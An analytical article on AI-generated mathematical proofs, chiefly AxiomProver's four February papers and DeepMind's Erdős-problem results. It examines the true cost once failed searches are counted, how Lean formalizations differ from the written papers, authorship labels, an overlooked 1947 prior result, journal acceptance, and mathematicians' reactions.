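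The researchers stopped each search after 3,000 episodes if it had not found a proof. The system solved nine of the 353 problems, including two questions that had been open for 56 years, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. That covers running the models but not training them. Axiom trains some of its own models, so a full account of its costs would have to include a share of the training cost.

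DeepMind then tested whether the system needed all its parts by running a basic agent, without AlphaProof or rankings, on the nine solved problems. The agent consisted of independent copies of a simple loop in which the model edits the file, Lean checks it, and the model leaves notes for the next episode if gaps remain. It solved all nine. The full system was two to five times cheaper on two of the harder problems, but cost about twice as much on the others. Neither smaller language models in the same loop nor AlphaProof alone solved any of the nine.

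This suggests that a strong general model with feedback from Lean can account for much of such a system's success. But the comparison used only problems that the full system had already solved, so it doesn't show how many of the 353 problems the basic agent would have solved if it had tried them first.

### The cost of failed searches

A few hundred dollars is a low price for the solution to an open problem, but it leaves out most of the work. DeepMind's researchers acknowledge that their figures do not capture the full cost of discovery, because finding out which problems were within reach was itself a large computational expense. If a successful search costs s on average and a failed one costs f, then

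$$\text{cost per result} = s + \frac{\text{failed searches}}{\text{successful searches}}\times f$$

DeepMind had 344 failures and nine successes, or about 38 failures for each success. If every search cost $300, the total would be $105,900, or about $11,800 per solved problem, which is 39 times the cost of a successful search. Failed searches probably cost more than successful ones, because they run to the 3,000-episode limit instead of stopping when a proof is found. If each failure cost $600 and each success $300, the cost per solved problem would be about $23,200. These amounts are illustrative because DeepMind did not publish the total cost.

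The ratio depends heavily on the choice of problems. DeepMind also ran its system on 492 open questions from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences and obtained 44 proofs that passed a manual review. That is one for every 11 questions, compared with one for every 39 Erdős problems. Axiom's own ratio is unknown. If the company made 40 attempts to get its four February results, and each attempt used the same computing power, then each result took ten times as much as the successful run alone, counting failed attempts. If it made only four attempts, each result took no more than its own run.

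Other companies have left out the same information. In August 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems whose main results had not advanced for at least a decade, and said each solution cost less than 2,000 dollars. Willison (2026), who writes a blog about software and AI, noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent 2,000 dollars on without solving them.

In a July 2025 discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive, Joseph Myers asked Harmonic, a competitor of Axiom, to commit that if its AI solved an open problem, the company would publish details of "all the other problems" at the same time as the solution.

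On PutnamBench, a collection of problems from past Putnam exams, *Eureka* reports token charges of 17 cents per problem, including every failed attempt. The figure is low partly because exam problems are much easier than open ones, so it is a poor guide to what Axiom spent in February.

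## From Lean files to journal papers

All four papers state, in almost the same sentence, that after AxiomProver had generated a solution, the human authors wrote the paper "without the use of AI", because Lean files are meant for a computer kernel and research papers for human readers. The Fel and dead-end papers share a grammatical slip in that sentence ("a Lean files"), so somebody evidently copied the paragraph from one to the other. Outsiders can't verify the claim, but they can see how much the papers differ from the Lean files.

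### Why a Lean proof reads so differently

The paper on partially regular primes gives the fullest account of how the proofs were written up. Chen and colleagues say that AxiomProver's proofs do not, at first glance, resemble the printed argument. The researchers had to work through the Lean script, reconstruct its ideas, and explain them without the routine detail. They list rewrite steps, coercions, side conditions and case splits as the kinds of detail that Lean makes explicit.

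One line of their paper is enough to show most of these. It uses the fact that the logarithm of n! is at most n log n. A mathematician sees this at once, since n! is a product of n numbers and none of them is larger than n. A Lean proof could go as follows:

- The factorial n! is a natural number, but Mathlib's logarithm takes real numbers. The proof has to convert n! into a real number and carry over what it already knows about it. This is a coercion.
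- To compare the logarithms of n! and nⁿ, the proof cites a lemma that works only for positive numbers. It must first prove that n! is positive, which is a side condition.
- It then replaces log(nⁿ) with n log n, a rewrite step.

People would also ignore n = 0, where log n is undefined, but a Lean proof has to cover it. Proofs often need a separate case for such a value, but this one doesn't because Mathlib defines log 0 as 0 and the inequality still holds.

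None of these steps is difficult, but a file of about 3,500 lines contains a great many of them, and they don't help a reader understand why the theorem is true. Chen and colleagues note that a Lean proof often uses whichever lemmas and tactics are most convenient for the library, while a human author would look for the argument that explains the most. Human authors can also cite in one line a classical theorem that AxiomProver had to prove.

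### What people added

The dead-end paper differs from its Lean file in content as well as style. AxiomProver's task covered every number base at once. Chen and colleagues instead proved the theorem for base 10, which is easier to follow, and then described in about a page what changes in other bases. They also wrote the comparison with the random model, worked out the numerical densities, and added an appendix on how to calculate them to any precision.

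Their printed theorem is stronger than the problem they gave AxiomProver. It bounds the error in the count of dead ends up to X by a constant times X/√(log X), whereas the task required only an error that becomes negligible compared with X. The explicit bound may therefore come from the authors, in which case Lean has not checked it. Such a gap would matter little here, since the argument for the bound is short and standard, but readers could easily miss it because the paper's abstract describes the argument as "fully formalized".

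For the Fel paper, Chen and colleagues worked out three numerical semigroups as examples, using a short human-written program that AxiomProver never received. A prover doesn't need examples, but for readers new to the definitions of K_p and T_n, these will probably be the most useful pages in the paper.

Ken Ono told Physics Today in April that finding the solution takes about 90 per cent of a mathematician's mental effort but may fill only a third of the research paper, with the rest repeating or framing what the community already knows. Ono has shares in Axiom, but the estimate seems reasonable for these papers. Much of the paper on partially regular primes, for example, concerns class groups, L-functions and modular forms, none of which were part of AxiomProver's task.

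### Who counts as an author

Mathematicians usually list authors alphabetically and don't say who did what. Three of the four papers, each with 21 authors, keep the alphabetical order but label each author's role, a practice more common in laboratory science. The dead-end paper lists three "mathematical contributors" (Evan Chen, Seewoo Lee and Ono), 14 "engineering contributors", and two people who are both (Kenny Lau and Jujian Zhang). The other two, Shubho Sengupta and Carina Hong (who publishes as Letong Hong), are "principal investigators", the usual term for the heads of a research project. None of the four papers lists AxiomProver as an author.

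The labels make sense for this kind of work. The engineers built the system that found the proof, so leaving them out would hide most of the labour, but many of them may have had no part in the mathematics. However, the labels are too coarse to show who chose the problem, wrote the input files, checked that the Lean statement was faithful, or wrote the text.

The journal version of the Fel paper seems to leave the engineers off the author list. Ono's publication list names only five authors for it: Chen, Lau, Lee, Ono and Zhang. The preprint labels the same five as mathematical contributors. A reader who saw only the journal reference would not learn who built the prover. The Chen–Gendron paper also has five authors, Dawei Chen and four of the same five people from Axiom.

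### Mirsky's result of 1947

When Chen and colleagues posted the dead-end paper, they believed that nobody had determined how rare dead ends are. The number theorist Kannan Soundararajan then told them that Leon Mirsky had published the result in 1947, in a five-page note in the *Quarterly Journal of Mathematics*. In a notice directly below the abstract, they attribute the mistake to their reliance on the 2024 paper by Miller and colleagues. They add that the Lean formalization still stands, but that they will not submit the paper to a journal.

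The mistake is easy to understand, because Mirsky's work, according to the notice, "seems to have been forgotten", and the vocabulary had changed since 1947. Mirsky's title is *Note on an asymptotic formula connected with r-free integers*. An r-free integer is not divisible by the rth power of any prime, so the square-free numbers are the case r = 2. The title contains none of the words someone in 2026 would naturally have searched for, such as "square-free", "digit", "walk" or "dead end".

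Chen and colleagues had also shown an earlier version to Steven J. Miller, a co-author of the 2024 paper, and Scott Kominers, who had just written about similar walks along the Fibonacci numbers. Both seemed likely to know the literature and both commented on the draft, but apparently neither knew of Mirsky's note.

Lean could not have helped, since its kernel accepts a new proof of a theorem even if Mathlib already contains one. A language model with access to the literature might have done better, since it can connect two descriptions of the same idea that share no words. Some weeks after the paper appeared, Ono told Physics Today that AI can help him make sure he doesn't miss a reference. The dead-end paper does not say whether anyone at Axiom tried this before posting it.

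The notice is prominent and candid, but the abstract above it still has the words "We prove" and doesn't mention Mirsky. The many readers who see only the abstract, on a preprint server or in search results, will take the theorem to be new.

Mirsky's earlier proof also weakens the run as evidence of discovery. Finding the formula unaided is the most impressive part of the dead-end result, but the proof had been in print for almost 80 years, so the formula, or a similar one, may have been in the models' training data. The models could equally well have derived it, because inclusion–exclusion and the Chinese remainder theorem lead to it fairly directly. Axiom has published nothing that distinguishes between the two explanations.

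### How open the other problems were

WIRED covered the four papers in *A New AI Math Startup Just Cracked 4 Previously Unsolved Problems* (2026). The headline was wrong about the dead-end problem, and the evidence that the other three were unsolved varies in strength.

The evidence is good for the two published conjectures. Chen and Gendron mentioned theirs in the abstract of a 70-page article in *Documenta Mathematica*, so it was not hidden, and one of them later co-wrote the paper that proves it. According to WIRED, Dawei Chen had recently spent hours trying to get a solution from ChatGPT, without success. This is one of the few known attempts on any of the four problems by someone outside Axiom, and it suggests that a general chatbot would not readily produce the solution, even for an expert. On the other hand, the conjecture is elementary number theory in a long article on geometry,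 so perhaps few number theorists, the people most likely to think of Jacobi symbols, had read it.

Chen and colleagues thank Leonid Fel and Tewodros Amdeberhan for discussions about the proof of Fel's conjecture. Fel would probably have known of any earlier proof.

The origin of the theorem on partially regular primes is less clear. In the abstract, Chen and colleagues write that AxiomProver worked from a statement of "the conjecture", but they don't name anyone who had conjectured it. They say only that the result is new to the best of their knowledge, and results like this are hard to search for. Because the methods are standard, a specialist might have noticed it years ago and never written it down, or might have included it as a remark in a paper on another topic.

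The number theorists Ken Ribet, Ashvin Swaminathan and Ila Varma commented on an earlier version of that paper. Ribet proved half of the theorem that links Bernoulli numbers to class groups, so few readers would be better informed. Their comments are less reassuring, however, because Miller and Kominers had read a draft of the dead-end paper too. Still, nobody seems to have pointed to an earlier proof since February, and at least one later paper cites the paper's theorem. The theorem is probably new, though the evidence is weaker than for the two conjectures.

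### Referees and journals

| Paper | Origin of the problem | People thanked for comments or discussions | Journal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen–Gendron | Conjecture published in 2022 | A referee | Reviewed; no journal announced |
| Fel | Conjecture published in 2022 | Amdeberhan, Fel, anonymous referees | *Journal of Combinatorial Theory, Series A*, volume 224 (2026) |
| Partially regular primes | No earlier source named | Ribet, Swaminathan, Varma | Not known |
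| Dead ends | Prompted by a 2024 paper | Miller, Kominers, Soundararajan | Authors will not submit it |

The Fel paper is the only one of the four with a confirmed journal. The journal was a natural choice because it had published the paper in which Amdeberhan, Fel and Ono proved Fel's other two conjectures. In the revised preprint, Chen and colleagues thank the referees for "helpful corrections" but don't specify them. That version still has the misprinted sign in one definition, so either the referees missed it or somebody corrected it only in the journal's copy.

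When Lean has checked the whole theorem, referees no longer need to search the proof for a gap, which is usually the slowest part of their work. They can spend their time on whether the statement is right, whether the result is new, and whether it is interesting enough to publish. Soundararajan checked whether the dead-end paper's result was new, though he was not its referee. If the paper had gone to a journal first, its acceptance would have depended on whether the editor happened to choose a referee who remembered Mirsky's work.

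A referee for the Chen–Gendron paper had more to check, since Lean had verified only one lemma. The central claims, including those about the limits of the formalization, seem to have survived review unchanged. In the abstract of the July 2026 revision, the authors credit AxiomProver with the proof, but with formalizing only the "combinatorial identity". The revision includes a commentary on what the system did and what it did not formalize. It closes with the fairly modest claim that a mathematician poses a conjecture and AI can assist with retrieving, reformulating and formally verifying the components.

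The report of the AXLE check makes this the best-documented of the four formal proofs. It was probably added during revision, since AXLE had no public release until March and the July bibliography gives 1 July as the date the authors consulted its website. The referee may have prompted the addition, or the authors may have made it on their own initiative.

In May 2026, Axios reported Axiom's announcement that five leading journals had accepted papers based on AxiomProver's proofs. More papers were under review, eight were available as preprints, and six were in preparation. Axios did not name the journals or the papers, so we can only narrow down which of the February papers were among the five.

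The Fel paper was very likely among those accepted by May, since Ono's publication list gave its volume number by 25 June and journals usually assign one some time after acceptance. The dead-end paper cannot have been among them, because its authors did not submit it. The Chen–Gendron paper may have been accepted by May, with the July preprint only updated to match the final text, or it may still have been under review. There is no public information on whether the paper on partially regular primes was accepted. At most three of the February papers were therefore accepted by May, so if each journal accepted a different paper, at least two of the five came from later work.

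Ono told Axios that Axiom was, to the company's knowledge, the first to bring this combination of a conventional paper and a machine-checked proof "into the journal literature in this explicit way". The claim concerns AI-generated proofs, since mathematicians had been publishing papers with their own formal proofs for years. The Fel paper fits Ono's description well, but the Chen–Gendron paper fits it only in part, because a reader checking the conjecture still has to follow a page of ordinary number theory.

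### How mathematicians judged the results

Almost all the public discussion concerned Fel's conjecture, the result Axiom Math had chosen to announce. In its post, Axiom called the conjecture "mathematically central" because it lies where number theory and commutative algebra meet. It also wrote that settling the conjecture took real algebra and "not just a clever one-liner".

Thomas Browning found the announcement "slightly overhyped". In the thread that Nguyễn started, he pointed out that the conjecture came from a recent paper with six citations, five from papers Fel had written alone and one from Axiom. The count may be slightly off, because Amdeberhan, Fel and Ono had also taken up the conjecture in 2025, but this hardly affects Browning's argument, since Fel was one of the three. Even if the conjecture belongs to a central area of mathematics, there is little sign that anyone outside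 Fel's circle was waiting for a proof. Browning still thought it interesting that AI had begun to tackle published conjectures.

The sharpest disagreement was about the phrase "theory-building math" in Axiom's social media announcement. Timothy Chow traced the idea to an essay by Timothy Gowers about two cultures in mathematics, one that mainly solves problems and one that mainly builds theories. Chow suspected that Axiom wanted to distinguish Fel's conjecture from the Paul Erdős problems that other AI systems had been solving. Chow saw no sharp line between the two cultures and objected that Axiom seemed to classify a conjecture by its subject area. Chow thought a real case of theory building would be an AI inventing a concept as fruitful as the scheme, which Alexander Grothendieck used to rebuild algebraic geometry.

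Adam Topaz agreed, and wrote that the formalized proof was "very very very far" from theory building. But Topaz was reading the wrong file, because the first link in the thread led to a different Axiom paper. That file needed modules for remainders and finite sums of whole numbers, which suggests that it was the Chen–Gendron lemma. After finding the right repository, Topaz noted that the Fel proof was less elementary and called it "pretty impressive to have been done by AI". Topaz did not return to the question of theory building, but the correction does little to support the claim that AxiomProver had done any. As Kevin Buzzard put it, AxiomProver had solved a problem so that Fel could build a theory.

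The shortness of the proof doesn't settle whether the problem was hard. Chow warned against the "egg of Columbus" effect, named after a story in which Columbus stands an egg on its end by cracking the shell and everyone then says that they could have done it. Chow would still call a problem hard if it defeated many people before someone found a short solution. Buzzard suggested that anyone who concludes from the proof's length that the conjecture was easy should try to prove it without looking at the proof.

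The test is a good one, but it measures the people attempting the conjecture more than the conjecture's difficulty. A mathematician's failure after an afternoon would show only that the problem isn't trivial, which Fel's own difficulties already show. An expert in generating functions might have tried the substitution z = e^t within an hour, but there is no sign that any such expert attempted the conjecture.

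Chow also used two television examples to describe what makes mathematics difficult. MacGyver gets out of trouble by using simple tools ingeniously, while the Borg of *Star Trek* succeed by absorbing everything that others know. From Axiom's description of the result, Chow guessed that AxiomProver was more like the Borg, but the finished proof uses a few familiar tools and looks more like MacGyver's work. The Chen–Gendron proof is closer to Chow's guess. In that proof, AxiomProver connected a question from the geometry of surfaces with two nineteenth-century lemmas, and Dawei Chen told WIRED that "everything fell into place naturally after that".
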